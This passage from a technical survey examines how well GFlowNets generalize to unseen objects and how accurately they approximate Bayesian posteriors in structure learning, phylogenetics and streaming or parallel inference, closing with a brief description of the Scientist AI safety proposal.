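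To compute the factor, the paper gives element 1 a very low score in the policy (−11.5) instead of ruling it out. The divergence is then about 1,200 with 32 elements and 460 with 64, compared with 1.3 and 1.2 for $\epsilon$-greedy exploration. For the same measured loss with 32 elements, the right-hand side is therefore about 23 times larger when training almost never picks element 1 than when it uses $\epsilon$-greedy exploration.

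The proposition explains the failure but can't be used as an error bound, because $\lesssim$ omits a factor of $|X|M/2$ that appears in the proof. Here $|X|$ is the number of objects, and $M$ is at least as large as every target probability and every ratio $P_F(\tau)/P_B(\tau\mid x)$. For a million objects with nearly equal probabilities, the factor can be as low as about 1/2. If one of the million has 10% of the target probability, the factor is at least 50,000.

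The chi-square factor also compares the training distribution with the uniform distribution, whereas the coverage ratio from the average-loss theorem depends only on places where the sampler and target disagree. Da Silva and colleagues note that uniform sampling is not necessarily the best choice, since the proposition doesn't account for how easily training reduces the loss. The same paper also derives PAC-Bayes bounds, statistical guarantees that extend a result on sampled trajectories to the distribution that produced them. If that distribution excludes element 1, these bounds give no guarantee about it either.

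### New combinations of familiar parts

Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, tested three explanations for why GFlowNets might do well on unseen objects:

1. They train on their own samples, which may be a favorable training distribution.
2. The flows and policies they have to learn follow regular patterns.
3. The difficulty depends more on how complicated the reward function is than on how the rewards are distributed.

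The states in the main test problem are all graphs with up to seven nodes, where each node has one of two colors. There are 72,296 states, few enough to compute the learned distribution exactly. The problem has three alternative rewards. The counting reward depends on the number of nodes of each color, the neighbors reward on the number of nodes with an even number of neighbors of the opposite color, and the cliques reward on groups of four fully connected nodes with at least three of the same color. Counting was the easiest reward for an ordinary network to predict from the graph, and cliques was the hardest.

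To build the held-out set, Atanackovic and Bengio picked random graphs with at least six nodes and withheld them along with every graph that can grow from them, so the withheld subgraphs never appear in training. About 35 picks withheld 10% of all states. Starting from five-node graphs would have removed about 4,700 states per pick, so the same 10% would have come from only two or three picks. Withholding a graph with all its descendants is a harder test than withholding single graphs at random, because a randomly withheld graph usually has close relatives in the training data.

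#### Learning the correct policy directly

In one experiment, Atanackovic and Bengio calculated the correct edge flows and step probabilities and trained networks directly to reproduce them on 90% of the states, without GFlowNet training. The networks also did well on the other 10%, and their overall error was sometimes lower than that of a GFlowNet trained on its own samples with no states withheld. A network trained on the step probabilities recovered the target slightly better than one trained on the edge flows.

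However, some information about the withheld graphs leaked into training, as the paper acknowledges. The correct flow through a small graph depends on the rewards of all graphs that can be built from it, including the withheld ones. The experiment therefore shows that networks can represent and interpolate these functions, but not that a GFlowNet would discover them without information about the withheld graphs' rewards.

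To test whether the functions follow regular patterns, Atanackovic and Bengio scrambled the data. When they randomly reassigned the rewards among the graphs, a network trained to predict them made almost no progress for a long time and then began to memorize them. The same happened when the network had to predict random step probabilities. The correct policy for the scrambled rewards was harder to learn than the original policy, but training did not stall in this way, so some regularity must come from how graphs grow into one another. This supports the second explanation, but only indirectly, because the experiment measured training speed and not accuracy on withheld graphs.

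Raising low rewards closer to the high ones, without changing their order, had little effect on accuracy for either the networks that learned the correct policy or ordinary GFlowNets. This result supports the third explanation.

#### Ranking withheld graphs

In a more direct test, Atanackovic and Bengio trained GFlowNets without the withheld rewards, using trajectories that walked back from randomly chosen visible graphs. They then ranked the withheld graphs by learned probability and compared this with the ranking by true reward. As a baseline, they trained an ordinary reward model on the same visible graphs. The table gives the rank correlation and the average rank of the best withheld graphs, counting from 0.

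| | Counting | Neighbors | Cliques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, reward model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Rank correlation, TB | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Rank correlation, flow matching (FM) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Best graphs, perfect ranking | 3.0 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
| Best graphs, reward model | 3.0 | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| Best graphs, TB | 62.7 | 43.4 | 18.1 |
| Best graphs, FM | 25.6 | 40.7 | 17.7 |

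The GFlowNets ranked the withheld graphs almost as well as the reward model did. Even in the worst case, the best graphs had an average rank of 62.7 out of about 7,200, which is within the top 1%. This is good evidence that a GFlowNet can identify promising new combinations.

The ranking of withheld graphs is much weaker evidence that the sampler produces them at the right rate. If the sampler produced every withheld graph a hundred times too rarely, the ranking would be the same. Atanackovic and Bengio say that these results do not show how much total probability unseen states receive. The example with element 1 shows that the training loss may not determine this total.

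### When the training distribution changes

Atanackovic and Bengio also trained GFlowNets on trajectories that the GFlowNets had not sampled themselves. They obtained these by drawing finished graphs and walking back from each one. They drew the graphs uniformly, according to their rewards, according to the sampler's current probabilities, or according to its current error. Even with no states withheld, some of these choices led to very poor samplers on the neighbors and cliques tasks. No choice was best in every case, but drawing uniformly or by reward usually worked best on the counting task.

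Yet the same GFlowNets had learned the rewards well. In this problem the sampler may stop at any graph, so its estimated flow and its probability of stopping together imply a reward:

$$\hat R(s)=F_\theta(s)\,P_F(\text{stop}\mid s).$$

This implied reward was reasonably accurate even on withheld graphs, including in cases where the learned distribution was far from the target.

One possible explanation is that the average error of the implied reward weights every graph equally, while errors at small graphs affect far more samples. If training draws finished graphs uniformly, only about one trajectory in 36,000 ends at one of the two single-node graphs. A sampler that wrongly stops at these graphs 10% of the time loses 10% of its samples, but this barely changes the average error over all 72,296 states. Training the sampler on its own samples would correct the mistake quickly, because one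 trajectory in ten would end at a single-node graph.

Atanackovic and Bengio also trained samplers on trajectories from a mix of the sampler's own policy and a second policy that reaches every graph equally often. On the two harder tasks, even a small share of the second policy sometimes made the learned distribution worse. The implied reward, however, was most accurate when all trajectories came from the second policy. On bit sequences and a 64-by-64 grid, samplers trained on other distributions still learned the target adequately.

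Atanackovic and Bengio conclude that training on the sampler's own samples is ideal. Their experiments do not establish this for unseen states, because they never withheld states from a sampler trained this way, a limitation they acknowledge.

### Rewards hidden at random and longer objects

Krichel, Malkin and colleagues (2024) propose a formal definition of generalization in *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks*. Let $\mathcal R_n$ be the average TB loss of the final network over the $n$ trajectories it trained on. The GFlowNet generalizes to a test distribution over trajectories if, with high probability, its expected TB loss on that distribution is at most some function of $\mathcal R_n$, $n$ and the test distribution. The bound is useful if it shrinks as $\mathcal R_n$ falls and $n$ grows. It limits only the loss on new trajectories, so bounding the sampling error requires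 a further theorem.

For a sampler that trains on its own trajectories, the paper derives a bound of this kind under the assumptions that $Z$ is known and that the TB loss never exceeds some value $K$. If $\ell$ is the expected loss on the sampler's own trajectories, the expected loss on trajectories from a perfect sampler is at most

$$\frac{K}{\sqrt2}\,\ell^{1/4}+\ell.$$

The earlier sampler gives 0.01% of its probability to a region that should have 10%. With $Z_\theta=Z$, $\ell$ is 0.016 and the largest loss is 48, so the bound is 12, while the true value is 4.8. But calculating the bound requires knowing the largest loss, which occurs in the region that training hardly ever visits.

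#### The stability result

Krichel and colleagues also prove that a small change in the rewards changes the sampler only a little. They assume that training reaches the global minimum of the TB loss for both reward functions, that the backward policy is uniform, and that both reward functions have the same total $Z$. If no reward changes by $\varepsilon$ or more, the probability of every trajectory changes by less than $\beta\varepsilon$, where $\beta=C/Z$ and $C$ is the largest backward probability of any trajectory.

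The proof uses the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ into $x$ at the global minimum, which is $R(x)P_B(\tau\mid x)/Z$. Since $P_B$ and $Z$ are the same for both reward functions, only a change in $R(x)$ can change this probability. On the four-trajectory graph, $Z=4$ and $C=1$. Changing the rewards from 1, 2 and 1 to 1.1, 1.9 and 1 raises the probability of the trajectory into $x_1$ from 0.25 to 0.275. This increase of 0.025 is a quarter of the 0.1 change in the reward of $x_1$.

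This result describes how the correct answer depends on the reward. It assumes the global minimum, which requires balance on every trajectory, including those never visited in training. It therefore doesn't describe how a network behaves on unseen states, because the assumption rules out errors there.

#### Hiding three quarters of the rewards

Krichel and colleagues ran experiments on a two-dimensional grid where each step either increases one coordinate or ends the trajectory. The reward is 1.001 in nine regions and 0.001 elsewhere. On grids from 8 by 8 to 30 by 30, they hid about three quarters of the cells at random. They tracked the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learned distribution and the full target, averaged over seven seeds. This divergence is a symmetric, bounded relative of the KL divergence.

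Samplers trained with detailed balance (DB) filled in the hidden rewards slightly better than those trained with TB. Krichel and colleagues suspect that learning state flows helps, which fits the accurate implied rewards in the graph experiments. But in those experiments, a network that learned the correct policy did slightly better than one that learned the correct edge flows, so it is still unclear whether learning state flows helps.

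The paper gives two accounts of how cells were hidden. According to the text, no trajectory that contains a hidden cell enters the loss, but according to a figure caption, the sampler is not allowed to stop in a hidden cell. The caption is probably right, because if three quarters of the cells were completely closed, the expected number of open paths would halve with each step, and the sampler could reach only about two cells on average. Training trajectories therefore most likely did pass through hidden cells, and only the rewards there were missing.

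In that case, the fact that forward-looking DB did better than both other methods is not evidence of generalization. Forward-looking DB adds known rewards of partly built objects to the estimated flow. Every cell in this grid is also a finished object, so the added rewards include the hidden ones. Krichel and colleagues caution that such rewards are usually unavailable in practice.

#### Beyond the training length

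In the length tests, a DB sampler could stop only after a limited number of steps. Krichel and colleagues then looked at the distribution it had learned over the whole grid. With a limit of 7 steps, it correctly located the unseen high-reward regions beyond the diagonal. With a limit of 12, it did worse on distant cells, those with a coordinate of 14 or 15.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. If the first test used the 8-by-8 grid, as the limit suggests, every coordinate value from 0 to 7 occurs in some training object, such as the cell (7, 0), and the longer objects only combine these values in new ways. No object within 12 steps has a coordinate of 14 or 15, so the second test also used input values that were absent from training. Its failure resembles the one with element 1. The tests are pictures of single learned distributions with evenly spaced reward regions, and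 they indicate little about how well a sampler would extrapolate to, say, larger molecules.

### Which of many flows the network learns

Several flows can produce the same target, as the first section showed, and the choice among them can affect how well the network predicts unseen objects. Shen and colleagues argue that even when two flows fit the training data equally well, one is better if it helps the network generalize. A sampler trains largely on its own output, so better predictions for unseen objects also improve its later training data.

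The modeller first chooses the construction steps, which determine whether there is more than one correct flow. There is only one if the sampler just appends letters to a string, but there are many if it can also add letters at the front, and the backward policy then determines which one applies.

Suppose a pair of letters in the middle of a five-letter string causes most of its reward. A uniform backward policy removes a letter from either end with equal probability. The author calculates that only 3/8 of the string's flow then passes through the state that contains just this pair, or 1/8 if the pair is at the end of the string. A backward policy that always keeps the pair sends all of the string's flow through that state. Both policies have an exact solution, but with the second, every good string in training raises the flow through the pair. A sampler that starts with the pair more often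 also produces it more often in strings it has never seen.

Shen and colleagues point out that TB and uniform backward policies can give too little credit to such substructures, and they propose a guided version of TB to correct this. They also add each possible next state to the network's input, as in the look-ahead network from an earlier section, which requires a similar amount of extra computation. The network can therefore favor a familiar next state even if the action that leads to it is new.

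In biochemical design tasks, changes of this kind improved training efficiency and convergence up to tenfold. But Shen and colleagues measured convergence by the samples' rewards, so the improvement does not show how accurate the sampler was on unseen objects. Atanackovic and Bengio did not test the idea either, because all their experiments used a uniform backward policy.

### Changing what training covers

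Random exploration is the simplest remedy for a missing element. If a sampler that picks six of 32 elements takes a random step 5% of the time, about 1% of its trajectories contain element 1, even if the policy never picks it. That is about 2,000 of 192,000 trajectories. If the reward depends on a particular pair of elements and the policy avoids both, the same amount of exploration produces the pair fewer than 20 times. Larger combinations would almost never appear. Raising the exploration rate helps, but the experiments with mixed policies suggest that it can also make the learned distribution worse.

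Replay trains the sampler repeatedly on objects it found earlier. Shen and colleagues fill a fixed share of each replay batch with the highest-reward objects and the rest with other objects seen so far. They then use the backward policy to sample a path back from each object. This can provide new routes to an object and stop the sampler from losing the ability to generate it, but it cannot introduce a part that none of the stored objects contain.

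The Teacher network from an earlier section samples where the loss is high, which directs training to known mistakes. This approach also depends on exploration to reach a new region first, because computing an object's loss requires knowing its reward. In the graph experiments, drawing objects according to the sampler's current error was one of the methods that did not work reliably.

### Training separate samplers on parts of the graph

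da Silva and colleagues propose to divide the state graph itself. Their method, Subgraph Asynchronous Learning (SAL), cuts the graph at a fixed number of steps from $s_0$ and assigns the states at the cut to several groups. For DNA sequences, for example, it reads the first few letters as a number and assigns the sequence according to the remainder of that number after division by the number of groups. A separate GFlowNet trains on each group and everything that can grow from it.

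Each of these leaf samplers starts from a state $s$ at the cut and learns both a policy and the flow $F_j(s)$ into that state. Its loss is the TB loss for the rest of the trajectory:

$$\left(\log\frac{F_j(s)\,P_F(\tau\mid s)}{R(x)\,P_B(\tau\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

A root sampler then learns to go from $s_0$ to the cut, with the estimated flows $F_j(s)$ as its rewards. To produce an object, the root sampler runs until it reaches the cut, then the leaf sampler for that group takes over. If both losses are zero everywhere, the sampled objects follow the target distribution exactly.

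Coverage improves because each leaf sampler starts inside its own part of the graph, so its training data do not depend on another policy reaching that part. The leaf samplers can also be trained in parallel. In the comparison of mode counts below, the single GFlowNet was trained for twice as many epochs as each leaf sampler to make running times about equal. In every task except the grid, a mode is an object whose reward would place it in the top 1% of randomly built objects.

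| Task | Measure | Single GFlowNet | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets, 16 of 32 elements | TV | 0.092 ± 0.001 | 0.072 ± 0.008 |
| Sequences of 8 symbols | TV | 0.126 ± 0.012 | 0.094 ± 0.005 |
| Sets, 50 of 100 elements | FCS | 0.061 ± 0.009 | 0.045 ± 0.001 |
| Sets, 16 of 32 elements | Modes found | 3,468 | 5,683 |
| 64-by-64 grid | Modes found | 256 | 1,024 |
| DNA sequences of length 8 | Modes found | 420 | 612 |
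| DNA sequences of length 10 | Modes found | 1,843 | 4,495 |
| Bit sequences of length 60 | Modes found | 5,712 | 23,164 |

Accuracy improves moderately, by about a quarter in each of the first three rows. The mode counts improve more, and SAL also found more modes when both methods used the same total number of epochs. SAL found nearly all of the about 655 DNA sequences of length 8 in the top 1%. These experiments show that SAL covers more of the graph, but they don't show whether it predicts unseen parts better, because none of them withheld states.

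SAL can also fail. When da Silva and colleagues deliberately chose poor starting states in each part, it found 352 modes, while the single GFlowNet found 5,553. In another test, they made the estimated flow of one part severely wrong, and the combined sampler collapsed onto some of the modes.

An error in the overall level of flow is harmless in a single GFlowNet but matters in SAL. Suppose two parts each hold half of the target, both leaf policies are perfect, and one part overestimates its flow by a factor of two. The root sampler then sends two thirds of the samples to that part, and the TV is 0.17. All log-imbalances within that part are equal, so their variance is zero and can't be used to detect the error. For SAL, the mean log-imbalance of each part must also be close to zero.

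### A held-out test

To test how a GFlowNet handles unseen objects, a practitioner can withhold some objects from training and evaluate the model on them afterwards. The sampler for actual use should train on everything, so the test uses a second copy with the same network, loss and training settings. The test has four steps.

**1. Choose what to withhold.** The rule should be one that every later construction step preserves, so that no route leads from a withheld state back to a visible object. For a sampler of molecules that only adds fragments, three rules correspond to the three kinds of novelty:

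- To test new combinations, withhold every molecule in which two particular common fragments are joined, and repeat this with several pairs.
- To test length, withhold every molecule with more than a certain number of fragments.
- To test missing parts, withhold every molecule that contains one particular fragment.

The held-out groups should be large enough to matter but leave most of the space visible. Holding out 10%, as in the graph experiments, is a reasonable start.

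**2. The withheld rewards stay out of training.** The tester discards every trajectory that enters a withheld group before computing the loss, which also makes the test possible for a sampler that trains on its own output. The policy must still be able to choose the steps into the group, since a sampler that cannot take them would fail automatically. The replay buffer, any rewards for partly built objects and the training data of a learned reward model must also exclude withheld objects.

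**3. Compare the withheld group with visible objects.** Draw objects uniformly from the withheld group $H$ and, separately, from the visible objects $V$, and calculate or estimate $P_T(x)$ for each of them. Then compute

$$g=\frac{\sum_{x\in H}P_T(x)\,/\,\sum_{x\in H}R(x)}{\sum_{x\in V}P_T(x)\,/\,\sum_{x\in V}R(x)},$$

where the sums run over the drawn objects. If drawing is not uniform, divide each term by the object's probability of being drawn. A correct sampler has $g=1$, and $g=0.1$ means that it makes the withheld group ten times too rare relative to everything else. The unknown $Z$ cancels.

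The sampler's own output gives the share $q$ of samples that fall into the withheld group. The share that the group should have is then

$$r=\frac{q}{q+g(1-q)},$$

and TV is at least $|r-q|$. For example, if 1% of the samples fall into the group and $g$ is 0.05, the correct share is 17% and TV is at least 0.16. If a few objects hold most of the group's reward, a uniform draw may miss them, so known good candidates from the group should be added and counted separately.

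**4. The test needs two controls.** The first is a copy of the sampler trained without withholding anything and evaluated on the same objects. The second is an ordinary network trained to predict $\log R(x)$ from the visible objects, as Atanackovic and Bengio did, and tested on the withheld ones. All of this should be repeated with several random seeds.

| Result on the withheld group | Likely cause |
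|---|---|
| $g$ is close to 1, and $\log P_T$ rises with $\log R$ at a slope of about 1 | The sampler generalizes to this kind of novelty |
| The ranking is good, but $g$ is far from 1 | The sampler recognizes good objects but gives the whole group the wrong share |
| $g$ is close to 1, but the slope is well below 1 | The sampler produces too many low-reward objects within the group |
| $g$ varies widely between seeds | The visible data do not determine the group's share |
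| The copy that trained on everything fails too | The objective, the network or the training is at fault, not a lack of data |
| The reward model fails too | The visible objects do not reveal the rewards of the withheld ones |

If $g$ varies widely for a withheld fragment, it can also vary widely for any fragment that rarely appears in the training of the sampler meant for actual use. In that case, it helps to count how often each fragment occurs in the training trajectories and add exploration for those that are nearly absent.

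## Judging a sampler of scientific hypotheses

When the objects are scientific hypotheses, a single sample is rarely of much use. People usually want a prediction that takes every plausible hypothesis into account. Here $x$ is a hypothesis about how some data $D$ arose, and its reward is its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data, $R(x)=P(x)P(D\mid x)$. The target $\pi(x)$ is then the Bayesian posterior, and the probability of an event $y$ is an average over it:

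$$P(y\mid D)=\sum_x\pi(x)\,P(y\mid x).$$

The user of a GFlowNet averages $P(y\mid x)$ over sampled hypotheses instead, which replaces $\pi$ with the learned distribution $P_T$.

### What sampling error does to a prediction

The total variation distance (TV) is the amount of probability that the sampler shifts from some hypotheses to others. In the worst case, it shifts all of it from the hypotheses that make $y$ most likely to those that make it least likely, or the other way round. The error in the prediction is therefore at most

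$$TV(P_T,\pi)\times\left(\max_xP(y\mid x)-\min_xP(y\mid x)\right).$$

The second factor is at most 1, so no predicted probability is off by more than TV. If all hypotheses put the probability of $y$ between 0.2 and 0.4, a TV of 0.05 causes an error of at most 0.01. For an expected cost, the second factor is the range of expected costs across hypotheses, and one very expensive scenario can make it very large.

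A bound on the absolute error is weak for rare events. With a TV of 0.01, the sampler may give an event with a true probability of 0.001 any probability from 0 to 0.011. A bound on the log-imbalance of every trajectory is much more useful. As shown earlier, $c=0.1$ keeps each hypothesis within a factor of 1.22 of its target probability, so every weighted sum of these probabilities stays within the same factor. The sampler's probability for the event then lies between about 0.0008 and 0.0012.

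Sampling noise adds further error. If one hypothesis in a thousand has some property, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten of them, and the estimate of the property's frequency has a relative standard error of about 32%. Reducing that to 10% takes 100,000 samples.

### Comparisons with exact posteriors

Most tests against exact posteriors concern causal structure. A Bayesian network is a graph without cycles whose arrows point from each variable to the variables that directly depend on it. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) trained DAG-GFlowNet to sample such graphs. It starts with no arrows, adds one at a time and can stop at any point.

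One experiment used 20 random networks on five variables, with 100 simulated observations and a separately trained sampler for each network. Five variables allow 29,281 graphs, few enough to calculate the exact posterior. For every pair of variables, the experiment compared the exact and learned probabilities of three features: a direct arrow, a directed path, and membership of one variable in the other's Markov blanket (the smallest set of variables that makes all others irrelevant for predicting it). The learned probabilities were strongly correlated with the exact ones.

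This is encouraging, but a correlation can be high even if the probabilities are systematically too large or too small. Correct probabilities for single arrows also don't guarantee a correct posterior. Suppose two arrows are either both present or both absent, with probability 1/2 each. A sampler that includes each arrow independently with probability 1/2 gets both arrow probabilities right, but its TV is 0.5. There are only 29,281 graphs, so TV itself would have been easy to compute. Deleu's thesis, *Generative Flow Networks*, also uses five variables for its comparison with the exact posterior. Six variables allow 3.8 million graphs, seven allow 1.1 billion, and 20 allow about $10^{72}$.

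Exact values for some features are available on larger problems. Deleu and colleagues used 5,400 measurements of 11 proteins in T cells under nine experimental conditions. For these data, other researchers had calculated the exact posterior probability of every arrow by dynamic programming, which doesn't require listing all the graphs. The score was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen arrow in a published reference graph gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen absent one:

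| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.816 |
| DAG-GFlowNet | 0.700 |
| Structure MCMC | 0.665 |

The exact posterior scores 0.816 rather than 1 because the data, the model or the reference graph is imperfect. If the two studies used the same data and scoring rules, the further drop to 0.700 comes from the sampler. A wrong posterior could happen to agree better with the reference graph than the exact one does, so 0.816 is not strictly an upper limit for any approximation, although Deleu and colleagues treat it as one.

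Evolutionary trees offer similar tests. *PhyloGFN* (2023) describes a sampler that starts with one single-leaf tree per species and joins two trees at each step until one remains. The prior is uniform over tree shapes, and a standard model of DNA mutation gives the likelihood. Seven species have 10,395 rooted tree shapes, which a computer can easily enumerate, while 11 species have about 655 million.

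### When nobody can enumerate the posterior

For simulated networks of 20 and 50 variables, Deleu and colleagues compared the samples with the graph that had generated the data. They used the AUROC and the expected structural Hamming distance, which is the average number of arrows one must add, remove or reverse to turn a sampled graph into the true one. DAG-GFlowNet was competitive with the other methods at both sizes, although its results varied more with 50 variables. Deleu and colleagues suspect that DAG-GFlowNet did not satisfy the balance conditions well enough at the larger size.

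Neither score measures how far the sampler is from the posterior. With 100 observations, the exact posterior also gives weight to many wrong graphs, so even a perfect sampler has an average distance above zero from the true graph. This distance also favors methods that return few arrows. In another test on the protein data, the reference graph had 17 arrows. DAG-GFlowNet's graphs had 11.3 arrows on average and a distance of 22.9. BCD Nets, the best of the seven methods, had 4.1 arrows and a distance of 18.1. A method that always returned a graph without arrows would have had a distance of 17, lower than all seven.

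Some exact checks need neither the true graph nor $Z$. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences, as $A\to B$ and $B\to A$ do. Under the scoring rule that Deleu and colleagues used for continuous data, equivalent graphs have equal posterior probability. One can therefore compute $P_T$ for several graphs in the same class and check whether the values agree. A sampler that gives one graph probability 0.3 and an equivalent graph 0.1 has a log-ratio error of 1.1. BCD Nets fails this test badly because its 1,000 samples contained only two different graphs, which came from different classes. However, a sampler can pass the test and still give whole classes the wrong probability.

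da Silva Henrique and Mesquita, in *Streaming, Distributed, and Asynchronous Amortized Inference*, consider direct comparison infeasible for spaces with more than about $10^{10}$ objects and recommend Flow Consistency in Subgraphs (FCS) instead, which cannot detect hypotheses that its random sets leave out.

Another option is a calibration test on simulated data. The tester draws a graph and its parameters from the prior, simulates data, trains a sampler on them, and repeats this many times. Of the arrows to which the samplers give a probability of about 80%, about 80% should be present in the graphs that generated the data. The test requires many training runs. It can detect overconfidence, but not a sampler that ignores the data and returns the prior, because such a sampler is perfectly calibrated.

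### Updating on new data

Data often arrive in batches, and training a new sampler on all the data after each batch takes a lot of compute. *Streaming Bayes GFlowNets* (da Silva, de Souza and Mesquita, 2024) instead uses the old sampler's distribution, $P_T^{old}(x)$, as the prior for the next sampler. The new sampler is trained to sample each hypothesis $x$ in proportion to $P_T^{old}(x)f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the probability of the new batch under $x$. This training does not use the old data, so it cannot correct the old sampler's errors.

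Their Proposition 2 adds up errors in log-probability: those of the old sampler, those of the new training, and those in both estimates of $Z$. For updates that minimize a KL divergence, Proposition 4 bounds TV by

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{KL}\;+\;TV\!\left(\text{old sampler}\times f,\ \text{old posterior}\times f\right),$$

where the second term compares the two distributions after normalization. The constant in the first term is too small. Suppose the old sampler is exact, the updated target gives two hypotheses probability 1/2 each, and the new sampler gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.020, so the formula limits TV to 0.07, but TV is 0.10. Pinsker's inequality for KL in one direction has the constant $1/\sqrt2$, which gives 0.1003.

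The second term can be much larger than the old sampler's TV. The sampler from earlier sections gives 0.01% of its probability to a region that holds 10% of the target. If the new data are 100 times as likely under the hypotheses in that region as under the others, the region's correct probability rises from 10% to 92%, but an exact update of the old sampler gives it only 1%. TV therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.91.

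da Silva and colleagues argue that old errors become negligible when the new batch is large. In the example, this is true once the new data favor the region by a factor of about a million, because the updated sampler then gives it 99%. The damage is greatest in between, when the data are strong enough to change the correct answer but too weak to overcome the old error. If the old sampler gave the region no probability at all, no amount of data would bring it back.

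The spread of the log-ratio $\log(P_T(x)/\pi(x))$, its largest value minus its smallest, behaves much better than TV. An exact update multiplies $P_T$ and $\pi$ by the same $f(x)$, so every log-ratio shifts by the same constant and the spread stays the same. In the example it is 7.0 before and after. An inexact update whose log-imbalances stay within $c$ adds at most $2c$. After $k$ rounds of training, this gives (the author's own calculation)

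$$TV(P_T,\pi)\le\tanh\frac{kc}{2}.$$

With $c=0.1$, the guarantee weakens from 0.05 after one round to 0.46 after ten.

Da Silva and colleagues trained samplers of evolutionary trees on 1,000 DNA positions per species, then updated them with 100 more. The table compares the update with retraining on all the data. The times are for 20,000 epochs.

| Species | Rooted tree shapes | Retraining | Update | Relative accuracy gain (TV) |
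|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10,395 | 2,847 s | 1,280 s | 0.00 ± 0.04 |
| 9 | 2.0 million | 3,779 s | 1,714 s | −0.02 ± 0.04 |
| 11 | 655 million | 4,822 s | 2,304 s | 0.00 ± 0.01 |

One update therefore saved more than half the time without a clear loss of accuracy. But the last column only compares the two samplers with each other, so two equally poor samplers would also score zero.

Accuracy fell over a longer series of updates with seven species. Da Silva and colleagues believe this is mainly because the posterior concentrates on fewer trees as data accumulate, which makes it harder to learn. Errors accumulating from one update to the next would produce the same decline. Retraining a sampler from scratch at each stage would distinguish the two explanations, because the new sampler would have to learn the same concentrated posterior but would not inherit earlier errors.

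In a task with sets of 18 elements chosen from 24, error was higher on the most concentrated of three targets than on the flattest. Total variation distance rose from 0.21 to 0.36 ± 0.24 for the balance loss and from 0.13 to 0.55 ± 0.38 for the KL loss, so some runs on the concentrated target were almost entirely wrong.

### Combining posteriors from separate data

Hospitals that cannot share patient records, for example, could each train a sampler on their own data. *Embarrassingly Parallel GFlowNets* (da Silva, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) shows how a server can combine such samplers without access to the data. If the data is split into $N$ parts, each local reward is the prior to the power $1/N$ times the likelihood of that part's data, so the product of all local rewards is the reward for the full posterior. The server trains a global sampler on the product of the local samplers.

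Suppose local sampler $n$ gives every trajectory between $1-\alpha_n$ and $1+\beta_n$ times its correct probability, and the server's own training is perfect. Theorem 3.4 then bounds the symmetric KL between the combined distribution and the true posterior by

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{1+\beta_n}{1-\alpha_n}.$$

For ten samplers that are each accurate to within 10%, the bound is 2.0, which limits TV to 0.71. The sum, $S$, also limits the spread of the log-ratio, and the author uses this to obtain the sharper bound $TV\le\tanh(S/4)$, which is 0.46 here.

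A small TV for each part guarantees nothing about the combination. Suppose there are three hypotheses and two parts, and most of the data in each part support a different one:

| Hypothesis | Posterior from part 1 | Posterior from part 2 | Combined posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98999 | 0.00001 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.00001 | 0.98999 | 0.08 |

Hypothesis B is the only one that scores acceptably under both parts. If each local sampler drops B and is otherwise correct, each has a TV of only 0.01. But the combined sampler then returns A and C half the time each and never returns B, so its TV is 0.83. Dropping B from just one of the local samplers would be enough to cause this.

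da Silva and colleagues relate such failures to a problem that researchers had already observed when combining MCMC runs from separate data. In one of their illustrations, the server reproduces the product of two learned distributions well, but the result is far from the target because one local sampler was badly trained. The server cannot detect this from its own loss, since it never evaluates the local rewards. Each local sampler needs to be accurate in relative terms even for hypotheses that look unlikely from its own data.

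### A wrong sampler or a wrong model

All the bounds and tests in the previous sections compare the sampler with the posterior, so they do not show whether the posterior is right. If the true hypothesis is missing from the space, the exact posterior may put most of its probability on a false one, and a perfect sampler will then draw that false hypothesis most of the time.

| What is wrong | A way to detect it | Remedy |
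|---|---|---|
| The sampler misses or misweights hypotheses | Compare $P_T(x)$ with $R(x)$ | Better training or a better network |
| No hypothesis in the space fits | Test predictions on new data | Add hypotheses |
| The prior favors the wrong hypotheses | Repeat the analysis with other priors | A better prior or more data |
| The data are few or selectively collected | Examine how people gathered them | More or better data |

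Comparing predictions with new data tests the whole system at once, so a bad prediction doesn't show which part is faulty. A good prediction doesn't prove that the sampler is accurate either, because the model's errors and the sampler's errors may cancel out.

One experiment in *Streaming Bayes GFlowNets* shows how a wrong target can pass unnoticed. For networks of five variables, the reward is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting coefficients for each graph. An extra arrow can never lower this reward, because its coefficient can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the reward has no built-in penalty for superfluous arrows. A Bayesian score does penalize superfluous arrows, because it averages over the coefficients instead of choosing the best ones. The sampler can follow the reward closely through several updates even though the reward is not a proper posterior over graphs.

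More data usually improve the posterior but can make the sampler worse. Deleu and colleagues found that their sampler was harder to train on larger datasets, where adding one arrow changes the reward drastically. For example, if an arrow raises the log-likelihood by 0.1 per observation, it raises the log-reward by 10 with 100 observations and by 1,000 with 10,000. A 1% error in the network's estimate of this change gives a log-imbalance of 0.1 with 100 observations and 10 with 10,000. Rescaling the log-rewards would make training easier, but the sampler would learn a flattened posterior.

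### The Scientist AI proposal

The accuracy of approximate posteriors is central to a proposal for safe artificial intelligence. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probabilities of events without having goals of its own. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases the design on the idea that an AI system can understand the world without preferring one outcome to another.

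*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal argument. Its Predictor answers questions like "how likely is $y$, given $x$?", where $x$ and $y$ are statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. The training data separate established facts from claims that somebody made, so that the Predictor learns to explain claims instead of repeating them. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the risk that releasing an answer would cause harm, and withholds the answer if that risk is too high.

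The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior $P_n$ given the $n$ training records. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this target from the true distribution $P^*$ and from the Predictor's estimate $Q$. The posterior $P_n$ can be wrong because of a poor prior or insufficient data, and $Q$ can differ from $P_n$ because computation is limited.

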